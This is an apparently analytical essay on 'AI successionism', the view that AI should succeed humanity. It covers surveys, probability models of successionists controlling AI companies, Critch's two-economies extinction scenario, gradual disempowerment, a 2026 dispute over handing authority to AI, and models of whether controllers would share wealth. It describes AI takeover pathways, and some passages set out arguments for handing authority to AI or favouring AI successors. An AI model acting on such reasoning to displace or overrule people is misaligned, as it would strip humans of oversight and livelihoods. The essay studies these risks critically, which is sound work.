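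This is the best evidence that successionists are not a silent majority among published AI researchers. Someone who wanted AIs to decide the future of life would be unlikely to deny them a vote. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a researcher could oppose giving the first conscious chatbots a vote and still hope that AIs in the distant future will succeed humanity. The sample also leaves out the many engineers at AI companies who never publish.

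Researchers were much more open than the public to creating conscious machines. Among researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build one and 59% disagreed, compared with 41% and 31% of the public. Building a successor requires a willingness to create a new kind of mind, but most people who would create one presumably expect to live alongside it.

A person can believe that an AI has moral status and still believe that humans should stay in charge, though people sometimes treat the first belief as a step towards wanting AI to take over. Similarly, a vegetarian may believe that pigs matter a great deal for their own sake without wanting them to hold political power.

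Predicting human extinction is even further from approving of it, so high estimates of extinction risk should not be counted as support for succession. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI experts, asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%. These answers are forecasts, like Nadia's, and a researcher who answers 30% may be campaigning for a ban. In 2024, Critch thought humanity had about an 85% chance of not surviving the transition to advanced AI, and he was working to prevent that outcome.

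The most recent evidence is about how fast researchers want AI to develop. More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

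Probably few of the signatories think that AI should replace humanity as soon as possible, but a successionist who is willing to wait could have signed. If the first superintelligent AI might feel nothing, as Seth's argument suggests, then someone who wants a conscious successor has good reason to slow down and check whether it is conscious. The signatories also asked for the ability to slow down, which someone can want as insurance without intending to use it. We can't infer much from a missing signature either, because some employees will have declined to sign because they disliked the wording or feared for their careers.

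### What the public wants

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) comes closest to a direct survey of views on succession, though it is now nine years old. It reports the answers of the first 14,866 people to complete a questionnaire that accompanied *Life 3.0*. Tegmark asked whether they wanted there to be superintelligent AI, who should control it if it arrived, what a future civilisation should strive for, and which of the book's twelve future scenarios they preferred. In one of these, "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people come to see the AIs as worthy offspring.

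Anyone who found the website could take part. Readers of a popular science book about superintelligence are unlikely to resemble the public, and there is no way to tell how many of them built AI. They also answered five years before ChatGPT, when superintelligence was a remote idea to nearly everyone. The results are useful only as history, but the question about the twelve scenarios was a good one, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI developers anything like it since.

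The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people regard animals and AIs, surveyed about 3,500 Americans in representative samples in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Since 38% and 69% add up to more than 100%, some Americans almost certainly wanted both legal rights for sentient AIs and a ban on creating them. These views are compatible, because people who think a machine could suffer have an extra reason not to build it.

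Wording can change these results a great deal. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public a year later about government bans on AI with subjective experience, only 31% were in favour and 41% were against. Their survey offered a neutral answer and "I don't know", and it used the term "subjective experience", which is drier than "sentience". These small differences may explain part of the gap.

More recent polls are mostly about superhuman AI and how fast companies should build it. Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute (2025) in the week to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Only 5% wanted companies to develop expert-level or superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", while 64% wanted an immediate pause until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, but other pollsters have found similar views. *Multiple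 Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults, depending on the wording, said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

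Someone might think AI is developing too fast and still welcome where it is heading, so questions about control are more informative. About eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Their concern shows that they don't welcome the threat, which an estimate of its likelihood would not show.

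The best recent poll on the subject, by Blue Rose Research, asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In addition, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

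Support for rule by superintelligent AI is presumably well below the 41% who didn't reject it, since some of them may have been unsure. On another question in the same poll, about a world without work, 65% were opposed, 20% were in favour and 15% were unsure. A person could also want a wise machine to run the world for people's benefit without wanting it to replace them.

All these polls are American, and people elsewhere may see things differently. The polls leave little doubt that AI succession would be very unpopular with the Americans who would have to live through it. But a controller, by definition, doesn't need their votes, so whether the public favors succession matters less than how likely a controller is to favor it.

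### From a small minority to the people in charge

Suppose that a share *p* of AI developers are successionists, and that *k* developers picked at random end up running the most powerful AI company. Each of them has a probability of 1 − *p* of not holding the view. The chance that none of them holds it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

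The middle column below shows the formula's result for a group of ten. The last column shows the chance that successionists make up at least six of the ten, enough to win a vote.

| Share of developers who hold the view | At least one in a group of ten | A majority of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 5% | 40% | about 1 in 360,000 |
| 10% | 65% | about 1 in 6,800 |

A randomly selected group of ten would therefore probably include a successionist if the top of Critch's range is right, but probably not if the bottom is. Even then, one successionist may not change the group's decisions, because the other nine can outvote that person, and someone like Piotr, who merely thinks a takeover would be acceptable, might not argue for one. If the group decides by majority, random selection almost never puts successionists in control.

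However, successionists may be more or less common among the leaders of AI companies than among developers in general, because leaders got there by founding the company, winning the confidence of investors or rising through the ranks. Someone who believes that creating a successor is humanity's greatest task has a stronger motive to start an AI company, and to give up everything else for it, than someone who finds the work interesting and well paid. On the other hand, investors, employees and governments would be wary of a chief executive who said that humans should make way, which could make successionists rarer at the top. But an ambitious successionist could keep quiet, so this pressure does more to stop leaders from stating such views than from holding them.

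Founders also tend to choose colleagues who think as they do, so leaders' views within a company aren't independent. In an extreme case, 5% of AI companies would have leadership groups made up entirely of successionists and the rest would have none. The overall share of successionists among leaders would still be 5%. Compared with the case where views are independent, the chance of finding at least one in a given group would fall from 40% to 5%, but the chance of finding a majority would rise from about 1 in 360,000 to 5%. Real companies are somewhere between the two cases. Successionists concentrated in a few companies would therefore be more worrying than the same number spread evenly across the industry.

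Votes aren't always equal either. If one founder holds most of them, the other nine people can advise the founder but not overrule them, so *k* is effectively one. The chance that a randomly chosen founder holds the view is then *p*. If the founder is well known, what they have said and done is much better evidence than any percentage for the profession.

### Why the view might spread

The share of successionists could also change as AI improves. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit explains why it might grow. He begins with people who are building very powerful AI despite knowing the argument that it could escape human control. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. It is also painful to think that AI may make human skills obsolete or kill everyone, and that resisting it may mean ending up on the losing side. These fears also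 clash with the familiar idea that new technology generally makes life better.

Kulveit argues that a belief which relieves this discomfort will tend to spread whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves much of it by casting AI's builders as heroes, human extinction as the handing on of an inheritance, and the winning side as the one that deserves to win. People can form the belief by combining ideas already in circulation, such as Moravec's "mind children", guilt about how humans treat animals, the moral prestige of campaigns against racism, and the old idea that history has a direction.

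Kulveit doesn't think most people deal with the discomfort by adopting successionism. More popular ways include telling themselves that it is better if the good guys build advanced AI, that safety work has to happen close to the action, or that the risk isn't very high. He calls successionism a "less common but unsurprising" result, which fits the low shares that Critch and Lanier suggest.

Chatbots might also help to spread AI successionism. When a chatbot persona claims to be conscious, the people who talk to it can become attached, protect it and give it money, and their attachment keeps it in use. AI companies work against this because they want their products to seem harmless. Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear.

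One commenter objected that somebody could write a very similar essay about AI safety. This is a strong objection. Believing that you are one of the few people who see a catastrophe coming also lets you see yourself as a hero on the right side of history, and it can bring you friends and a career. Abolitionists may have enjoyed feeling righteous, but they were still correct about slavery. Almost any strongly held belief can be explained by rewards like these, so such an explanation can't show that the belief is false.

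Kulveit accepted much of this, replying that he had "somewhat overlapping concerns" about the spread of pessimism about AI and had notes for an essay on it. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, his explanation would weaken a true belief as readily as a false one, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

The account is more useful as a prediction about who will become a successionist. Kulveit says that the discomfort is greatest among people closest to building human-level AI, and that it grows as such AI gets nearer. Successionism should therefore be more common at the leading companies than in university departments, and more common now than in 2024. But there is also a simpler reason to expect more successionists at the companies. People who already like the idea of machine minds may be more likely to take jobs building them. To distinguish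 the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same engineers about their views before they joined and again a few years later.

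## How could the belief leave ordinary people with less?

A controller who thinks AI should succeed humanity could leave ordinary people worse off without wishing them harm, most simply by giving them nothing. A controller could also let machines outbid people for land and electricity, grant AIs rights that outweigh human ones, hand over authority altogether, or gamble with everyone's survival. Some of these choices are much harder to undo than others. Competition between companies could cause most of the same losses even if nobody believed in succession, so it takes care to tell when the belief is to blame.

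### From belief to loss

Someone who controls AI's gains may give people nothing if they think that money spent on people is taken from AI minds they consider better. People without wages would then lose food, housing and medicine. This loss is the easiest to reverse because the money still exists and the controller or an heir can start paying at any time, but that would be too late for anyone who had already died.

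Payments help only if people can buy what they need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output climbs. Say a controller pays everybody $20,000 a year when food, rent and heating cost $10,000. If demand from data centres and robot factories trebles those prices, people are $10,000 short even though their payment hasn't been cut. Producers might also stop supplying some goods that people need at any price, while virtual entertainment and mood-altering drugs stay cheap. A successionist controller could cause all this deliberately by giving machines priority for resources. If it later changed course, it could ration electricity differently within a day, but it would need years to turn a factory site back into farmland or rebuild a neglected supply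 chain for insulin.

A controller might also give AIs property or votes of their own. If the AIs are conscious, they may deserve some, and such rights need not hurt anybody, but the AIs' share can grow quickly. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. If AIs start with 1% of all wealth and it grows by 30% a year, while people's 99% grows by 3%, the AIs own more than people do after about twenty years. People are still about 80% richer than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence over what the economy does. It becomes absolute disempowerment if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because the AIs outbid them for land.

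Voting power could shift to AIs faster than wealth. If a town of 10,000 people gave the vote to a million copies of one program, people would have about 1% of the votes. The copies could then block any attempt to take the vote back, and if they were conscious, taking away their rights might be a serious wrong in itself.

Handing authority to an AI is different because people can lose out even if the controller means well. A controller may sincerely promise every living person a comfortable income and then let an AI make the decisions. If the AI later judges that the money would do more good elsewhere, no human can overrule it. People then have no one they can hold to the promise, they may lose the income too, and they can regain either only if the AI agrees.

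The belief could also do damage before there is any wealth to share, by making a controller more willing to risk a catastrophe. Suppose that delaying the launch of a powerful system would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%, but would cost 3% of the value of a good future, because a less careful rival might get there first. Someone who thinks extinction would destroy all value gains 5% by waiting and loses 3%, so they wait. Now let *s* be the value that someone places on a world with only machines in it, as a fraction of the good future. Extinction destroys only 1 − *s* of the value, so waiting is worthwhile only if

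0.05(1 − *s*) > 0.03

which means that *s* must be below 0.4. Someone who thinks a machine-only world would be half as good as a shared one would launch at once, even if they would be sorry to see people die. Nobody can reverse extinction. The belief changes the sum only for disasters that leave a worthy successor behind, however.

### Critch's two economies

Critch, who guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI developers accept human extinction, has also explained how such a small group could help cause it. He uses "the human economy" to mean industries that serve people but not machines, such as farming, health care, education, entertainment and care of the environment. The machine economy is made up of the industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight.

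The machine economy now depends on the human one, because mines need miners, and miners need food and doctors. Once machines can run the mines, factories and power stations, and build more of themselves, that dependence ends. Investment flows to whatever grows fastest, so the machine economy expands and the human economy shrinks. Critch expects people to eventually die of pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or some mixture. In 2024 he put the chance of this at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that humanity goes extinct after losing control of one of the first human-level AIs. He thought most of the danger of ceding control lay between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die in the decade after that.

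Obedient AI doesn't prevent any of this, because it will expand a mining company if the owner tells it to. The farms and hospitals keep going only if someone wants them to, and Critch worries about owners who don't care whether people survive, or would rather they didn't. He expects the people who tolerate the change to gain power from it, because they can use machines in ways that others refuse to, until they die too and AI systems replace them.

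Critch lists six sources of the attitude. Some people care more about their own goals or their group's than about humanity, and some are fixed on a short-term aim. Misanthropes think humanity deserves to disappear. Others would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, out of love for an AI partner, or because they see AIs as humanity's children. Critch points out that people with different motives can work together without saying which one they have.

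Only the last three sources clearly involve welcoming AI or posthumans as successors. A selfish owner need not think AI should replace anyone. Critch compares such owners to tobacco executives, who don't think smokers should die. Much of the danger he attributes to successionism would therefore remain even if nobody held the view.

He proposes strengthening the industries that serve people, so that powerful businesses have a commercial reason to keep their customers alive and to lobby for laws that protect them. He has a stake in this idea because he co-founded a health care start-up, though he says the theory led him to the company.

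The people who replied to Critch were mostly unconvinced by the remedy. One asked how humans would keep favourable laws without the economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch answered that, almost by definition, humans must keep some such power to survive. Another called the balance between industries "a suspiciously high level of abstraction" and expected a flaw to appear once someone worked out the details. A third thought machines would grow so much faster than anything specifically human that hospitals and farms would soon be too small to matter.

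Two objections concerned the forecast itself. The first was that technology able to run an economy without people could probably also kill everyone quickly, so it isn't obvious why the slow version would come first. Critch accepted that any extinction within ten years would most likely be quick, and said his slow version could take until 2050. The second objection was that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power. If the decline takes years, they have time to notice and stop it, and AI may help them see where things are heading. This second objection seems the best reply to Critch. It fails only if the tolerant minority gets rich enough to outweigh everyone else before the rest agree there is a problem.

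### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

According to Mills, who cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions, the Anthropic employees at the centre of the November 2026 dispute agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep it. They reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which people ought to use if they crash less often than human drivers.

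Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that humans will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay, describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. In such an economy, each person's share would depend on the AI's judgement, and a company founder's promise could not change it.

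An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. In his own reply, Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it do tasks such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He would accept limits on using AI to build the next AI, and slower deployment where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. Axios stood by its story.

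Wang and Altman had already warned against a handover, which Altman too called a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Both sides had commercial reasons to comment. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before, and its rivals gain if customers and politicians think it wants to hand the world over to AI. Since the chief executives' stated positions are nearly the same, the quarrel is poor evidence about which of them would share AI's gains.

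Trusting AI to decide well for humans is not successionism, since by these employees' own standard an AI that let people starve would be a failure. Many others merely expect a handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation "the silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He despises it. OpenAI published his lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. Connor Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but that figure can't be used as the number of successionists.

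Good motives don't make a handover easier to reverse, though. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He sees only one alternative that is no worse, which is not building superintelligence. If he is right, even a controller devoted to humanity could lose the power to provide for it.

### Would it happen anyway?

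Governments funded by oil tend to listen to their citizens less than governments funded by taxes, because they need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put every government in that position. States have treated people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If most revenue came from AI companies and machines staffed the army and police, a state would lose little by ignoring the public.

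The same reasoning applies to companies. About 60% of American output goes to paying for labour, and about 70% of output is consumer spending, so businesses mostly make things for people who earn wages. Once AI is cheaper than workers, a firm that keeps them, or insists on human oversight of every decision, loses business to firms that do neither. Wages disappear, and production shifts to whoever still has money. Every manager involved may regret this, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of it requires a deliberate scheme. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, and describes people ending up unable to afford basic needs. But it bases that pathway on a published scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it adds little independent support.

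Profit and competition could therefore lead companies to refuse transfers, outbid people for energy, hand decisions to AI and race ahead despite the danger. Giving AIs the vote is the only item on the list that wouldn't obviously profit any company, though a company that controlled the AI voters might profit from it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks good intentions offer little protection, because organisations all end up bringing AI about faster "no matter what the original goal".

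Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this picture leaves out resistance. In gradual scenarios, he says, each harm reinforces the next and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has rarely happened with earlier technologies. There is already some opposition. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity costs. Ball adds that people who expected AI to sideline humans would have predicted far more joblessness by now, given what today's systems can do, but he admits he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete human ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance could fail because automated surveillance and policing could stop protests before they had any effect. If so, resistance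 is much more likely to work early on, while companies and governments still need people.

The belief would matter most after the competition is over. A controller with no serious rival could feed everyone and lose nothing important, so competition could not explain why people still went hungry. Two controllers in an arms race, by contrast, might each say that every spare power station had to go to defence. Competition could also make a belief more dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideologies which ruined their followers used to die out with them, but that this limit weakens once machines can spread an ideology and act on it.

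### Telling the causes apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Researchers could use these figures to see how much influence people had lost, but not why. To find the cause, they would need cases in which the most profitable decision differs from the one a successionist would favour.

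| What happens | If competition is the cause | If successionist belief is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A rule makes all rivals support people equally | Resistance weakens, since nobody falls behind | Resistance continues |
| One company gains a lead that nobody can close | It can afford to spend more on people and safety | It still puts machines first |
| People offer more for electricity than machines can earn with it | The owner sells to people | The owner keeps it for machines |
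| Similar companies have leaders with different views | They treat people much alike | Successionists' companies treat people worse |

The electricity case is the most useful because it also helps distinguish belief from greed. An owner who only wanted money would sell to the highest bidder, so refusing the highest bid suggests another motive. But the owner might expect the machines to earn more later, so a single refusal wouldn't prove much.

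Companies seldom publish their reasons for such decisions, but lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public. According to Mills, litigation revealed an old Anthropic slide about the company's vision for a better world that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Minutes of a meeting about who gets the electricity would be much better evidence of a company's reasons than this slide.

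## If sharing were cheap, would a successionist controller still share?

Some successionist controllers would still share, depending less on how rich they are than on what they want for the successors. A controller who cares about living people and at some point feels that AI has enough would give people more as output grew. One who always wanted to spend another dollar on AI would give people the same sum whether the economy was a thousand times its present size or a million times. One who gave people no weight would pay them only for some other reason, such as fear of unrest.

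### What an income for everyone would cost

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give the strongest version in print of the argument that sharing would be cheap. They point out that whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid or nothing makes little difference, because neither achieves much. If a state were so rich that 0.1% could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, the choice between 0.1% and nothing would matter enormously, but the choice between 0.1% and 10% might hardly matter. For such a state, "the key thing is to ensure that it does not give 0%". They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive number.

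Others have made the point more loosely. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) reports an earlier claim that even tiny shares of an astronomical output would be fortunes. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes, half joking, that even if oligarchs captured everything, your worst case would be owning a moon. He relies on a pledge by the head of one AI company to give away a tenth of his wealth, which wouldn't help if someone else ended up in control.

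Suppose a controller pays $10,000 a year to everyone alive, children included. For about 8.3 billion people, that comes to $83 trillion a year. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the world will produce about $126.3 trillion of goods and services this year at market exchange rates, so the payments would take 66% of it. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises world output to $222.8 trillion and lowers the share to 37%. The 37% figure is the better guide if each person is meant to receive what $10,000 buys in the United States.

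| Size of the economy | Share needed, market exchange rates | Share needed, adjusted for prices |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 66% | 37% |
| 10 times larger | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| 100 times larger | 0.66% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.066% | 0.037% |

In the largest of these economies, the controller would keep more than $999 of every $1,000.

Bostrom and colleagues also calculated that paying a more generous income of $40,000 to each of the 7.6 billion people then alive, using 5% of world output, would require output to grow 50 to 75 times. Their arithmetic is right, and with this year's figures growth of 30 to 53 times, or five or six doublings, would be enough. World output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so that much growth would take roughly two centuries at the same pace. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that after human-level AI the economy could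 double every year or even every month.

People could lose their wages long before sharing becomes cheap. If the economy doubled every year, a controller who waited for it to grow a thousandfold would wait ten years, and many people without an income would not survive that long. Growth also gives a patient controller a reason to wait. A dollar invested through those ten doublings becomes about a thousand dollars, so anyone who cares mainly about the successors' eventual wealth would see early payments to people as the most expensive.

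People could also be well off and have no say. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a published scenario for treating a permanent underclass, "albeit one that is rich by 2026 standards", as a tolerable trade-off for an otherwise wonderful future. Receiving $10,000 or even $1 million one year doesn't give people the power to enforce the next year's payment.

### A model of the choice

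A small model illustrates when extra wealth would help people, though its weights are invented.

A controller has wealth R to spend each year. They spend h on humans and the rest, R − h, on successors. The weight w measures how much they care about human welfare, and s measures how much they care about successors. As in Amina's case, each doubling of h does humans the same amount of good.

Now suppose that the value of successors has no such limit, and ten times the money always produces ten times the value. The controller wants the largest possible value of

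w ln(h) + s(R − h)

An extra dollar for humans adds w/h, which shrinks as h grows. An extra dollar for successors adds s every time. The controller stops giving to humans when the two are equal, which happens at

h = w/s

Humans get w/s regardless of R, unless R is smaller than w/s, in which case they get everything. If w/s is $83 trillion, the controller would pay everyone $10,000 before preferring to spend on AI. That total is most of the world's output today. In an economy 1,000 times larger, people still get $10,000 each, and the controller spends all the new wealth on successors.

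Suppose instead that successors have diminishing returns too, as the digital mind competing with Amina did. The controller then maximises

w ln(h) + s ln(R − h)

and the best choice is

h = R × w/(w + s)

If humans get a fixed share of everything, a controller who cares 999 times as much about successors as about people gives people 0.1%. That is $15 per person today and about $15,000 per person in an economy 1,000 times larger. In that larger economy, the controller could care roughly 1,500 times as much about successors and still pay everyone $10,000.

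If w is zero, humans get nothing under either formula. The table compares what each person would receive in a year.

| Controller | Today's economy | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on successors' value, w/s = $83 trillion | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| No limit on successors' value, w/s = $0.83 trillion | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Diminishing returns for both, s = 999w | $15 | $15,000 | $15 million |
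| No weight on humans | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Vast wealth helps people in the third row because the controller runs out of good things to do for the successors. After the first quadrillion dollars, more money does little for them, so spending it on people looks better by comparison. In the top two rows, the controller never runs out. Giving a person $100 more takes exactly as much from the successors as it did when the world was poor, so the controller has no reason to become more generous.

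The formulas favor humans because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a controller with even faint concern for people would do anything to avoid leaving them with nothing. Real people with faint concerns often give nothing. Replacing ln(h) with ln(1 + h/k), where k is a fixed sum, removes the infinite penalty. When successors' value has no limit, humans then get w/s − k, or nothing if w/s is less than k. When returns diminish for both humans and successors, humans get nothing until R passes sk/w, and a growing amount after that. If k is $1,000 a head and the controller cares 999 times as much about successors as about humans, the payments start when the economy is about 66 times its present size.

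Bostrom and colleagues describe a threshold of this kind. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and a little about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor and discourages it once the country is rich enough. The record isn't encouraging. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. The world grew many times richer in that time, and plenty of people care a little about animals. We may still be below the threshold, but so far greater wealth has mostly meant more meat. Humans are better placed than farm animals because they can complain and because most people care much more about other people than about chickens.

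Forethought also argues for optimism on the grounds that most people's selfish wants have rapidly diminishing returns, while their wish to do good is satisfied slowly or never. If they became millions of times richer, even those with a weak wish to do good would spend nearly everything on it. The argument works differently for successionists, whose idea of doing good may be to create successors. Concern for living people could then be one of the wants that are satisfied early, like the desire for houses and holidays, and the rest of the money could go to creating successors.

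Forethought is cautious about the argument. It estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If 6% of an economy 1,000 times larger were given away and split equally among everyone, each person would receive about $900,000. But donors choose their causes, and a successionist might count running happy digital minds in a data centre as charity.

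### Minds that get more out of each dollar

Whether successors' value levels off depends partly on what the successors are like. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human can.

They describe nine ways this could happen. Digital minds could be cheap to run, with no need for housing, transport or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could leave out boredom, which makes human pleasures fade. They might also create pleasures stronger than any that people feel. Animals had little evolutionary need for pleasure as intense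 as pain, because an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating is worth as much. And if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist.

These possibilities matter most if the controller sees no limit on successors' value. If successors then get 120 times as much value from each dollar, s rises by a factor of 120, and a controller who would have given each person $10,000 gives $83 instead. If the controller sees diminishing returns of the kind in the model for both people and successors, greater efficiency only adds a constant to the successors' total, so the best division stays the same and people get as much as before.

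Each digital mind might have diminishing returns, as people do, but total value could still grow without limit because the controller can make more minds. Suppose a digital mind is perfectly content on $100 a year. A controller with ten times the money can run ten times as many, and if each new mind counts as much as the last, value grows in proportion to spending. This makes total utilitarians, who add up well-being across everyone who exists, the hardest case for sharing. Someone who mainly wants a thriving machine civilisation to exist can be satisfied once there is enough of it.

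*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating these two routes. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could become very numerous, which would make only the group's claim large. The objection is correct about the definition, but the distinction makes little difference to a hungry person, who loses out to a billion modest claims as surely as to one enormous one.

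Experts seem to take the prospect of very many digital minds more seriously than that of individual minds with an extraordinary capacity for welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting, and asked them to assume that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. Most doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would add much to total welfare within ten years of that first arrival. But the median estimate was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

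### Giving humans 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They say the third is about 99.99% as good as the best option for a total utilitarian, and may be "90+%" as desirable as the best option from an ordinary human point of view.

The 99.99% follows directly if value rises in step with resources. The 90% is a judgement, and it depends on a very large economy. If the economy were 1,000 times the size of today's, 0.01% of it would come to about $1,500 per person, a tenth of current world output per person. Paying everyone $10,000 out of 0.01% would take an economy about 6,600 times the size of today's. Shulman and Bostrom envision an even larger economy, with wealth "many orders of magnitude" beyond current totals. At a million times today's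 output, 0.01% would give each person $1.5 million.

Even a 0.01% share is 90% as good as having everything only if welfare approaches a ceiling as income rises. In the model, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, so going from 0.01% to 100% would always be a big improvement. It would add as little as a tenth to people's welfare only if their incomes were already around 10^36 times the level at which life is barely worth living, which no economy will provide. If there is a ceiling, people could get close to it at a fairly low income. Suppose welfare is zero at $500 a year and every tenfold rise in income closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Then $5,000 a year already gives 90% of the maximum. Most people would probably agree that a second billion dollars adds little to a life, so the "90+%" is reasonable for a rich enough world.

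The more serious problem is that only some controllers would find a percentage persuasive. "99.99% as good" would satisfy someone willing to settle for nearly the best, but a strict maximiser looks at the amount given up. In an economy a million times the size of today's, 0.01% is a hundred times everything the world now produces, and a total utilitarian would count the huge number of happy lives it could support. Shulman and Bostrom say that once super-beneficiaries exist, the simple utilitarian conclusion is to give them everything "and let humanity perish" when people are no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and they propose the compromise partly because the simple view could be mistaken.

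The two sides could also divide resources by place, as in Forethought's deal to keep nearby space for human values. *Stratified utopia* suggests that each side could then get about 99% of what it wants. A successionist would give up very little in the end, but such a split doesn't help in the early years, when Earth's land, metals and power stations are all that anybody has and a controller in a hurry would want the same resources that people live on.

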